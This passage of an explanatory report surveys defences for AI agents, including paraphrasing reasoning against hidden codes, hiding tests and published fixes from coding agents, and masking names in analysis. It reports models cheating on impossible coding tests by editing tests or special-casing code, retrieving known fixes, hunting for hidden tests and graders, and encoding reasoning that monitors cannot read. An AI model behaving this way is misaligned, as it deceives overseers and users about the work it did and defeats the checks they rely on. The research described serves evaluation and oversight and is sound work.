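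This is a good answer to the claim that isolation only makes agents less useful. An office worker who has to approve every message gets less help from an assistant than the usual scores suggest. But Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. The testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment approved most of the dangerous commands and grew less careful as they received more requests. Fewer requests may help people pay attention, but one careless approval of John's list would authorise all ten actions.

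### What developers recommend

Microsoft now recommends tags and policies for agents that can take high-stakes actions. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which the user, Alex, asks an assistant to handle unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex confidential sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. A reply based on both emails can therefore go only to people on both lists:

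{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The assistant can't send the reply to Marco without Alex's approval. The rule prevents the leak even though nobody, including Marco, is attacking the assistant. Microsoft has added experimental support for such tags to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, but only for some tools. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, supports both tags and the two-model arrangement.

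OpenAI also advises limiting the damage from attacks that succeed, but the protections it describes for ChatGPT let the acting model read outside text. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds only up to a set amount, because some customers will lie. Training leads ChatGPT to refuse most attempts to extract private information. If ChatGPT tries to send something it learned in a conversation to an outside party, a separate check either blocks the transfer or shows the user what ChatGPT would send.

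This approach preserves more of the agent's abilities than CaMeL does, but it depends on the check recognising a dangerous transfer. OpenAI also uses automated attacks to search for new weaknesses, as its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes for its web browser. Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) reports the company's view that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

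*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents need to revise their plans as they learn more, and that some security decisions require a model's judgment because no fixed rule covers them. Limiting what that model sees and decides would make it easier to defend than an agent that reads everything. Ambiguous cases would still go to a person. The email assistant, for example, could send today's schedule automatically but ask the user before sending a contract to an address it found in an email.

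## Paraphrasing a model's reasoning to remove hidden messages

An agent that never sees an attacker's email still reads a lot of text that it wrote itself. When a model reasons before answering, each new sentence depends on the ones before it. Developers have people or other models check this chain of thought for signs of trouble, but that works only if the reader can see all the information the model is using. For example, a model could in principle format a list with bullets in some cases and numbers in others, then answer differently depending on which it had used, and a monitor would see only an ordinary list. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking text is called steganography.

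Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, describe how training might encourage models to hide messages in their reasoning. Developers reward correct answers, but they may also penalise reasoning that is long or that people dislike. A model that encoded the penalised steps in its choice of words could use them to answer correctly and still avoid the penalty.

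The remedy is to have another model paraphrase the reasoning. The first model then continues from the reworded version, with its original wording deleted from the context.

### A code made of opening sentences

To show that a hidden code could be useful to a model, Roger and Greenblatt taught one to GPT-3.5-Turbo (the June 2023 version). The model had to answer political questions in the way that would please the user. The user gave only a birth year and said whether they had liked the president elected when they were a certain age. For example, if a user was born in 1961 and disliked the president elected when they were 11, that president was Richard Nixon, and the user is probably liberal.

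When the model had to answer immediately, it matched the user's politics 54% of the time. Roger and Greenblatt then trained it to begin with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for an election year. The sentence for 1972 was "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand." With this code, the model matched the user's politics 80% of the time. Randomly chosen opening sentences gave no such benefit. A reader would have seen a polite preamble and an opinion, with no sign that the model had worked out the user's politics. But the code was hard to learn, and in two of six training runs the model failed to use it accurately despite 2,000 demonstrations.

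All 18 sentences mean roughly "I'll think about this first." A paraphraser that preserves only the meaning could turn them all into the same sentence, losing the election year. If the model had instead written that Nixon won in 1972 and the user disliked him, the paraphrase would keep both facts, and a monitor could read them. *Hand and Brain* (Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues) later found that information carried by choices of content survives paraphrasing.

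### What "3 bits per kilobyte" means

In October 2023, Roger and Greenblatt measured how much hidden information survived paraphrasing. They wrote programs that hid random messages in answers by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 7B. They then had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the answers and used the programs to try to recover the messages. The questions came from a set of general instructions and a set of maths problems.

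Under the right conditions, the paraphrased answers carried less than about 2 bits each. One bit distinguishes between two possibilities, so 2 bits can pick out one of four messages. The answers varied in length, and the shortest kind averaged about 750 characters, or 0.75 kilobytes. That gives

2 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2.7 bits per kilobyte,

which is roughly the paper's main figure of 3. A kilobyte is about 170 words of English, and 3 bits can pick out one of eight messages. By comparison, the Llama 2 answers to general instructions contained about 780 bits of entropy, a measure of how much freedom the model had in what to write.

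The figure is an average that Roger and Greenblatt estimated from how often a whole message arrived intact. For a long message, the estimate is roughly the message's length multiplied by its success rate, so a 30-bit message that gets through 5% of the time counts as about 1.5 bits, even though all 30 bits arrive one time in 20. The total also grows with the length of the reasoning. If the figure held for 100 kilobytes, the text could carry 300 bits, or about 37 characters.

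This result depended on several conditions. The paraphraser saw the question and kept only what helped to answer it. A separate check penalised answers that looked odd, such as those with unexplained acronyms. The paraphraser also had to be too weak to read the code, since a model that could read it might preserve it in the new wording. Roger and Greenblatt excluded attacks aimed at the specific paraphraser, because a developer could train the paraphraser to resist them.

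Their programs could run many steps and share secret settings, so the result may overstate what a model could hide unaided. But a much stronger model might find codes that people wouldn't think of, or write text that a weaker, trusted model couldn't paraphrase well.

### Whether models rely on hidden codes

If a model depends on a code hidden in the wording of its reasoning, paraphrasing that reasoning should make its answers worse. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (July 2023), using an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters. They reworded the beginning of the model's reasoning, let it continue from there and asked for an answer. They did not reword the end because it usually stated the answer, which a paraphrase would repeat. Accuracy hardly changed on any of eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

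Most of those tests were unlikely to detect a code. The reasoning averaged only four sentences, and on seven of the eight sets it raised accuracy by less than 5 points or lowered it. The exception was algebra problems, where the reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%.

In 2025 Anthropic ran a more demanding test on an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a version saved partway through training. This model wrote long reasoning in a scratchpad before it answered. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 scratchpads that had led to correct answers on maths problems. They then trained two copies of the base model, which had not yet had the training that produced this reasoning, one on the original scratchpads and the other on the paraphrases.

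Each copy then solved new problems from start to finish in the style it had learned. The accuracy of the copy trained on paraphrases was very close to that of the other copy, with a sampling error of about one percentage point, which suggests that the original wording did not carry much of the useful information. The content of the reasoning did matter, because copies trained to leave the scratchpad empty, or to fill it by counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly.

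The paraphrases may have preserved part of a code. But even if they had broken only a fifth of it, the small difference between the copies would mean that hidden messages could explain at most about 7 of the more than 50 points of accuracy that the scratchpad added.

This is good evidence that the checkpoint did not rely on hidden codes for maths. Maths was a sensible place to look because developers train models heavily on it, and a code might develop simply to save space. But a model has no obvious reason to conceal how it solves an equation, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks where a monitor might object to the reasoning.

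Anthropic repeated the test in February 2026 with 11,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, and in April with 9,000 from Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Sonnet 4 did the paraphrasing both times. For Opus 4.6, a new prompt made it copy large chunks of the original less often than the 2025 paraphraser had. In both tests, the two copies again performed very similarly. Because the test was expensive, Anthropic ran it on earlier checkpoints rather than the finished models.

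Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that this test is hard to interpret whatever the result. Similar scores could mean that the code survived paraphrasing, or that the base model never learned to use the code in the original scratchpads. A lower score after paraphrasing could simply mean that the paraphraser dropped a necessary step.

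Reasoning can be incomplete even when it contains no hidden codes, and paraphrasing can't restore what the model left out. When Anthropic told models to carry out a secret side task, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the task in its reasoning 74% of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time.

### Measuring what an overseer misses

In February 2026, Anwar and colleagues proposed a measure that compares how much the same text helps two models with a task. One is the receiver, which may know the code, and the other is a trusted overseer of similar ability that doesn't. Each model attempts the task with and without the text. When a model may be hiding its own reasoning, the receiver is the model that wrote the text. The measure doesn't require anyone to know what innocent reasoning looks like.

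Suppose the task is to say whether a coin ends up heads or tails after a series of flips, and the text is a model's working. These figures are invented:

| | Correct without the text | Correct with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Overseer | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

Anwar and colleagues call the difference between the gains the steganographic gap. Here it is 40 points. Dividing it by the receiver's gain shows how much of the text's usefulness the overseer misses:

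1 − 10/50 = 80%.

To test the measure, they trained models to use code words for heads and tails. When the overseer knew none of the receiver's four code words, it missed 92% of the text's usefulness. When it knew two, it missed 29%. The gap also shrank when an overseer had more time to reason about the text, because it worked out the code more often.

A paraphraser can reduce the gap by making the text less useful to the receiver or more useful to the overseer. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to make it more useful to the overseer. They rewarded paraphrases that reduced the gap and penalised those that changed the receiver's answer. The trained paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap, and the text remained just as useful to the receiver, so the paraphraser worked by revealing the message to the overseer. A second paraphraser, trained without the reward for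 reducing the gap, did not make the text much clearer to the overseer. The experiment shows only that the training can work, because its code of four words for the two sides of a coin is far simpler than anything a capable model might develop.

The measure also depends on choosing the right task. In another test, Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers alone. An overseer could still use the numbers to predict the answer, so the gap for that task was close to zero. The gap was large when the task was to find sentences the researchers had inserted, in which the model appeared to say it was being tested, because the overseer could no longer find them reliably.

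A gap of zero doesn't mean that the text is harmless, either. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to summarise loan applications and then decide on them using only the summaries. In the training data, Welsh applicants were always accepted and English ones always rejected, and the researchers penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to write warmly about Welsh applicants and coldly about English ones. An overseer could predict the decisions from the summaries as well as the model could, so the tone was not a secret code, but it was still a proxy for nationality, like the colleges and clubs in the hiring tests. A paraphraser that preserved the tone would pass the bias on.

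### What rewording costs

Roger and Greenblatt estimated that, at October 2023 prices, having a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, paraphrase GPT-4's output would add 5% to the price and 50% to the waiting time. The delay was that large because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4. A model that has to continue from the paraphrased text must also pause for each paraphrase.

Paraphrasing reduces quality more on some tasks than on others. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, it hardly affected maths explanations but reduced scores on general instructions by 8%. They expected larger losses where exact wording matters, as in poetry. Code is also difficult, because a paraphraser may not know whether it can safely change the order of two commands.

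Paraphrasing can also introduce errors. In one example from the 2025 scratchpad test, the model correctly calculated that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then decided to double-check. The paraphraser turned this into a statement that the calculation was wrong. Such errors may become more likely as reasoning gets harder to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and more jargon-filled than that of earlier models.

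Some wording helps a model reason even though it carries no hidden message. Phrases such as "Wait, actually" often come just before a model checks its work. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested the effect of changing a model's reasoning partway through, in models including Distill-Qwen-14B. Paraphrasing roughly halved how often the models expressed doubt afterwards, from 15.3% to 7.6%. It also reduced the accuracy of their final answers more consistently than any other change in the study, including deliberately misleading ones. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is therefore weak evidence of a hidden code.

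In an exploratory part of the 2025 work, asking the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks reduced its accuracy on maths problems by 7%, even before any paraphrasing. That is a large loss of accuracy for removing codes that didn't appear in the scratchpad tests, so occasional testing currently seems better justified than constant paraphrasing. Training a model to continue from paraphrased blocks might avoid the loss, but the model might then learn a code that survives paraphrasing.

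## Hiding tests and published solutions from coding agents

Programmers often give a coding agent tests along with its task. Tests are short programs that run the agent's code on sample inputs and check the results. They help the agent find its mistakes, but they cover only some cases, so code can pass all of them without doing what the programmer asked. Developers also train models by rewarding code that passes its tests, which can teach a model to treat passing as the goal. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a measure of success without achieving the measure's purpose.

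Suppose a programmer wants a function that recognises prime numbers, but one of the tests wrongly treats 7 as not prime. An agent that reads the test can add a line that makes the function give the wrong answer only for 7. It would have no reason to write that line if it had never seen the test.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks that nobody can pass honestly, because it is usually hard to tell an honest pass from a cheat. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests for 349 real bugs from open-source projects and 103 programming puzzles so that the tests contradicted the written request. In the "one-off" version, one test required a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, an extra check required a different result from the same input. Any pass counted as cheating, since the instructions told agents to follow the request,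 leave the tests alone and stop if a test was faulty.

In October 2025 they reported results for eight models, all released that year. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bugs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. GPT-5 also passed 54% of the conflicting bugs, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles.

On the conflicting bugs, the Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. A longer version of *ImpossibleBench* describes a test that required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrote a correct solution, noted the contradiction and left the test alone, as instructed. After five failed submissions, it changed its solution so that the error code would count as equal to any string, and passed. Allowing agents up to ten submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting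 bugs from 33% to 38%.

These rates are less exact than they look because altering the tests broke some of the test files. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026) reused the benchmark but left out 54 of the one-off bugs and 66 of the conflicting ones for this reason. Zhong and colleagues had checked that the original fix failed the altered tests, but this didn't catch the broken files, because any fix fails when the test file can't run. An agent that repaired such a file would have counted as cheating, although a programmer might have welcomed the repair.

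### Hiding the tests or locking them

In the main experiment, agents could read and edit the test files. Zhong and colleagues also tried making the files read-only and hiding them. Hiding the files brought cheating on the bugs close to zero, and most of the few remaining passes came from code that tried to allow for unexpected tests. But agents did worse on the original tasks when the files were hidden.

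Read-only access to the tests restored honest performance and prevented agents from editing the tests, which made it particularly effective for Opus 4.1. However, agents could still write special code for tests they could read.

Agents probably do worse without the tests partly because tests often contain requirements that the request leaves out. Suppose a shop asks for a function that makes delivery free on "orders over $50", and a test requires free delivery on an order of exactly $50. An agent that can't read the test won't learn that the shop meant to include $50, so it will follow the request as written and fail.

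The bugs in ImpossibleBench came from SWE-bench Verified, where such mismatches are common. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, chosen from tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least

0.276 × 59.4% ≈ 16%

of the whole benchmark. Some of the performance that agents lost when they couldn't see the tests may therefore reflect missing requirements rather than poor programming. A designer who hides the tests should put everything they require in the request.

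A designer can also show the agent some tests and hold back others. If a visible test uses a $60 order and the agent writes code that makes delivery free only for orders of exactly $60, the code will fail a hidden test with a $75 order. On programming puzzles, however, *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that held-out tests added little to the detection of cheating, and that a model judge was already highly effective in clear cases.

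Judges may need more help with larger programs. Zhong and colleagues' judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on bug fixes, which involved larger programs. In one case they missed, Claude Opus 4.1 justified code that contradicted the request by saying it preserved "backward compatibility", and the judge, Claude Opus 4, accepted this explanation. Anthropic withholds an agent's explanations from Claude Code's checker to avoid the same kind of mistake.

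### Telling the agent to stop

Zhong and colleagues also tested two remedies that don't hide anything from the agent. The first was a stricter prompt: a loose prompt told the agent to follow the request and leave the tests alone, while the strictest also told it to stop if a test was faulty and not to write code just to pass it. The second let the agent end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. The table shows cheating rates on the conflicting tasks.

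| Model and tasks | Loose prompt | Strictest prompt | Strictest prompt and option to ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, puzzles | 92% | 1% | – |
| o3, puzzles | over 85% | 33% | – |
| GPT-5, bugs | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| o3, bugs | – | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, bugs | 55% | 50% | much smaller effect than for GPT-5 and o3 |

The stricter prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on puzzles but was much less effective at preventing cheating on bug-fixing tasks. The option to ask for help greatly reduced cheating by both OpenAI models and reduced their honest performance relatively little.

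Instructions therefore sometimes work, although they failed when models were told to ignore race, gender or which side the user was on. A likely reason is that an agent can stop when told to, whereas ignoring a fact requires it to undo that fact's effect on its judgment. The option to ask for help also lets the agent finish without passing the tests.

Instructions not to cheat still don't work reliably across models. In *Every Model Cheats* (July 2026), Kouremetis tested such instructions on 22 models using 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strongest warning reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but warnings increased cheating in four models. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test. Kouremetis treats these prompts as an easy first layer of protection that can't replace limits on what the agent can access.

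Other text in the context can also weaken a strict prompt. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the conflicting bugs in November 2026. With the strict prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 29% of them, but on 74% when it also received notes it had written while correctly updating outdated tests in other tasks. The notes often included a rule like "when a test disagrees with the code, update the test". Such notes barely affected Claude Fable 5. A designer whose agent keeps notes between tasks may therefore need to withhold some of those notes.

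Hiding tests and published solutions may be less necessary with the newest models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December 2026 report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Sealing off published solutions

An agent can also pass a test by finding someone else's answer. Many coding benchmarks use bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the fixes are often on the web. A fix may also be in the agent's copy of the project if its git history (the record of changes to the code) continues past the date of the bug report.

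In June 2026, Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, measured how often a coding agent retrieved a fix rather than working it out. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that a model audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The auditor read the task and everything the agent did, but Cursor didn't tell it whether the agent had passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. Across all runs, the agent found the fix on the web in 57% and in the git history in 9%.

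Cursor then repeated the benchmark without access to either source. A program removed the project's history before the agent started and blocked internet access, except to sites that supply standard software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Opus 4.8 could probably have solved most of the tasks it looked up. Retrieved fixes accounted for

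63% × 87.1% ≈ 55%

of all tasks, which leaves about 32% that it passed through its own work. Without access to the fixes, it solved 73%. If that includes the original 32%, it also solved about 41 of the 55 percentage points it had previously looked up, or roughly three-quarters.

### What the lower scores measure

Cursor published results for more models on a similar benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. The table shows each model at the highest effort setting Cursor reported.

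| Model | Open access | Sealed | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points when the models had open access to the history and the internet, and by 6 when both were blocked, so more than half of the apparent progress depended on access to those sources. Opus 4.6 also swapped places with Composer 2.5 in the ranking, rising from last to third.

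The American standards agency NIST argued in late 2025 that unintended solutions spoil a measurement even when the agent breaks no explicit rule. The score no longer reflects the ability the evaluator wanted to test, and comparisons become unfair to models that attempt the task as intended.

But the drop reflects more than cheating. Blocking the internet also blocks documentation that an honest programmer would use. And a published fix may pass a badly written test that rejects other correct solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026 because many tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt, since Cursor's agents tried to cheat more often when told to work without stopping.

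Cursor has a commercial interest in how coding models rank, and it prefers benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But its own model had the largest drop in the study on SWE-bench Pro, and other organisations have found or guarded against the same problem. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied fixes from project histories. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says the research group blocks internet access and removes later git history when it runs that benchmark. Code Newsletter's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 4.8, ElevenLabs drops Dubbing v2* gives Anthropic's launch score for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro as 69.2%, much closer to Cursor's sealed result than to its open one.

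A test of how well an agent works in a real project should usually allow access to the project's history and the web, because programmers routinely use both. Cursor recommends that evaluators decide which ability they want to measure and then report what the agent could access.

### When agents search for what is hidden

Hiding an answer doesn't stop an agent from looking for it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) tested models in an environment with no route to the answer, and nearly every model still tried to find one. The attempts included searching the project's history, inspecting the files where git stores it, and searching the computer for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code.

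Models in that study did this mostly on the hardest problems, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on bugs that had been easier before they were altered. Gui's problems had honest solutions, so a model had less reason to search when it could find one itself. The altered bugs had no honest solution, and a model may have needed to understand a bug fairly well before it could fake a fix. Gui argues that models learn to search for answers in training environments that leak them. If so, developers should block access to the answers during training as well as testing.

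Hidden tests protect an evaluation only if the agent can't reach them. In Cursor's study, one agent obtained the hidden test files and copied the exact error message they required into its code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) documents agents that reasoned about hidden tests and the grading program when choosing their final code. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation with the evaluation group METR. It found that when agents in a July evaluation broke rules, they apparently did so most often to learn how the scorer worked. A hidden criterion can therefore become a target. Stating every requirement in the request, while keeping the test cases hidden, might give an agent less reason to look for them.

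## Replacing names with codes in scientific and financial analysis

A model blocked from looking up an answer online can still remember it. When a user asks a model to rank the items in a supplied table, the model draws on what it learned about those items in training as well as on the table. The user usually can't tell from the answer how much came from each source.

*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, April 2026) gives an example from cancer research. Anthropic's Claude received data on 100 genes and ranked the 20 best drug targets for colorectal cancer. It put KRAS, a well-known cancer gene, first and cited its "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", meaning that drugs against it already exist. The data contained nothing about existing drugs. When the code Gene_088 replaced the name, Claude ranked the gene fifth.

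### Ranking the same items twice

In Cuccarese's method, a program replaces every name with a code and shuffles the rows. Each item has the same code in every table, so the model can still connect the tables. The analyst also rescales, groups or deletes other columns that could reveal a name. One fresh session of the model ranks the coded items, and another ranks the same items with their names. A program then translates the codes back so that the analyst can compare the two lists.

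Comparing scores given with and without names can reveal whether a gene's fame affects its score. Suppose a model gives each of four genes a score out of 10 based on the supplied data, but when the names are included, it inadvertently gives 20% of the weight to how famous each gene is.

| Gene | Data | Fame | 80% data + 20% fame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 7.4 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 6.8 |
| C | 7 | 10 | 7.6 |
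| D | 4 | 9 | 5.0 |

A laboratory that can test two genes would choose A and B from the coded list, but C and A from the named list. Fame lifts C above B because their data scores are close. D is almost as famous as C, but its data are too weak for fame to help. If the laboratory could test three genes, it would choose A, B and C from either list, so counting the genes the lists share would miss the effect of the names.

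The comparison can't show which list is better. If C is famous because drugs against it work, a laboratory looking for a safe choice may prefer the named list, while one looking for new targets may prefer the coded one. Cuccarese claims only that blinding lets the analyst see how much the names matter, not that it improves accuracy.

### Results for drug targets and shares

Cuccarese compared the two lists for four cancers. A scoring formula chose the 100 candidates for each, and Claude ranked the top 20 using seven measurements, such as how often tumours carry a mutation in the gene.

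| Cancer | Genes on both lists | Approved drug targets found, with or without names |
|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 18 of 20 | 6 of 6 |
| Pancreatic | 16 of 20 | 1 of 1 |
| Colorectal (one subtype) | 18 of 20 | 1 of 1 |
| Glioblastoma | 15 of 20 | 3 of 3 |

Using names instead of codes changed 16% of the list on average. With names, PTEN rose from 15th to 3rd in glioblastoma and RNF43 from 20th to 6th in pancreatic cancer. In colorectal cancer, SCN1A fell from 2nd to 11th and KCNH7 from 6th to 17th, although both had strong data.

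Hiding the names did not cause Claude to miss any of the approved targets. This was an easy test, though, because the formula that chose the candidates had been developed to rank approved targets highly. Claude also produced each list only once, so some of the 16% may be ordinary variation between runs. Ranking the coded genes twice would have shown how large that variation is.

The code Gene_088 may not have hidden KRAS from Claude, either. Cuccarese warns that a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify the gene, yet Claude cited a frequency of 42.1% in one of its explanations for Gene_088. In another, it mentioned mutations in the "GTPase domain", a detail that is not among the seven measurements listed in the paper. If Claude recognised the gene, the comparison understates how much Claude's memory affected the ranking.

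In a second test, run five times, Claude chose the 20 best-value investments from about 500 large American companies, with and without their ticker symbols. An average of 13 companies appeared on both lists, so the symbols changed 35% of the choices. Showing the symbols raised the health insurers Elevance and Cigna in four of the five runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Cuccarese recommends the method when the data contain information relevant to the decision, the model's training covered some of the items much more than others, and someone will act on the result. It is the wrong method for tasks such as literature review, where the user wants the model's own knowledge.

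### Hiding chemistry in six steps

Cuccarese compared only full names with full codes. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, March 2026) withheld information at six levels and tested three sizes each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The models saw up to 1,000 molecules with a measured or calculated property, then predicted that property for new molecules. Each molecule appeared as a string of letters and symbols describing its structure.

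At some levels, the researchers flipped the sign of the property's values and rescaled them to a range from 0 to 100. At the last two levels, they also swapped every symbol in the structures for an arbitrary one and removed all mention of chemistry.

The middle columns of the table show the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions and the true values, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows the share of 45 boiling points listed on Wikipedia that all nine models together reproduced to three digits in a separate test. The models had memorised many of these boiling points.

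| What the model was told | Solubility in water | Lipophilicity | Atomization energy | Boiling points reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Property's name, original values | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 61.1% |
| 2. Property's name, rescaled values | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 10.2% |
| 3. "Molecular property", original values | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 51.4% |
| 4. "Molecular property", rescaled values | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 2.1% |
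| 5. "Sample property", coded structures, original values | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.4% |
| 6. "Sample property", coded structures, rescaled values | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.3% |

Hiding the property's name did little to prevent recall, probably because the models could recognise boiling points from the example values. Rescaling worked on weaker models, but stronger ones could often work out the new scale. Even at level 4, when Gemini 2.5 Flash got the first digit right, it also got the second digit right 56% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. Recall fell to roughly chance level only when the researchers also coded the structures.

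Full blinding hardly affected predictions of solubility, but it halved the correlation for lipophilicity, which measures how readily a substance dissolves in fat rather than water. The models do not seem to have memorised the lipophilicity values. Given no examples, they matched only 0.33% of them to three digits, not much more than the 0.13% in a dataset published after their training. Blinding therefore seems to have removed general chemical knowledge, which a chemist would want the models to use.

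Prior knowledge can also conflict with the supplied data. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation for atomization energy, the energy needed to break a molecule into separate atoms, rose from about 0.06 at level 1 to 0.44 at level 6. Busch and colleagues think the model's prior knowledge of this property was misleading. Some of the gain may come from rescaling, because the original values were large negative numbers that other models also handled badly.

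In 19 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, the models did worse with 60 examples than with none, perhaps because 60 were enough to contradict the models' prior assumptions but too few to correct them. In 21 of the 27, they did better with 1,000 examples than with 60.

A simple statistical method that counted the characters in each structure reached correlations of 0.89, 0.40 and 0.90 on the three properties. No language model clearly beat it under full blinding, so an analyst who has to hide this much information may not need a language model.

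### Hiding company names in financial news

Testing a trading strategy on old news can make it look better than it would have been at the time, because the AI model's training data may include what happened next.

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, studied the effect of hiding company names from GPT-3.5. The model classified each headline as good or bad for a company's share price, and a simulated investor bought or bet against the shares for a day accordingly. In a second version, they replaced the company's name with "Blahblahblah". They did the same with product names, since a headline about a new iPhone would identify Apple.

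On headlines from the years covered by GPT-3.5's training, hiding company names raised the average daily return from 0.25% to 0.31% in one collection and from 0.11% to 0.14% in another, before trading costs. Only the second increase was statistically significant. If the model was using remembered outcomes, hiding the names should have reduced its profits. Glasserman and Lin concluded that the model's general knowledge of the companies had interfered with its reading of the headlines, which they called the distraction effect.

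For example, GPT-3.5 rated Pfizer's plan to buy the drug company Allergan for $160 billion as bad for Allergan's shares. With Allergan's name removed, it rated the same news as good, and the shares rose 6% in the next trading period. The deal collapsed six months later and the shares fell 15%. The model's first rating may have reflected the collapse, which was irrelevant to the next period's return. For headlines published after the model's training ended, hiding the names made no statistically significant difference in either collection.

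Telling a model to ignore what happened is not a substitute for hiding the names. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether American economic growth would exceed 2.5% in later quarters. It was right 98% of the time for quarters before its actual training cutoff, but 40% of the time for quarters after it.

Names alone can lead a model to trade. In *From Knowing to Doing* (May 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues gave Step-3.5-Flash a list of Chinese shares and no market data. The model traded when the list used real tickers but kept its money in cash when the list used codes.

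When the model could also look up price data, it explained its choices differently with tickers than with codes. Given tickers, it described one company as a "liquor leader", which it could not have learned from prices, whereas given codes it cited only figures such as recent returns. Its median return hardly changed (−2.1% with tickers and −1.8% with codes), so a model can explain its decisions differently without making better ones.

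Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, replaced the names of large American companies with codes and found that models could still predict returns weakly. This ability disappeared when they shuffled the predictions among the companies. But shuffling would remove the effect of remembered outcomes as well as real skill, so this check can't show that the codes stopped the models from relying on memory.

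### How much useful information masking destroys

Accuracy may drop after masking because the model can no longer recall the outcome, or because it has lost information it needed to understand the text. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, separated these two explanations by using 2,488 company earnings calls from after the models' training ended, so the models could not have memorised what happened next.

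They give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. This is a bad sign at a retailer close to bankruptcy but may be good news at a profitable technology company cutting costs. After masking, both announcements say that FIRM_1 will lay off NUMBER_1 employees.

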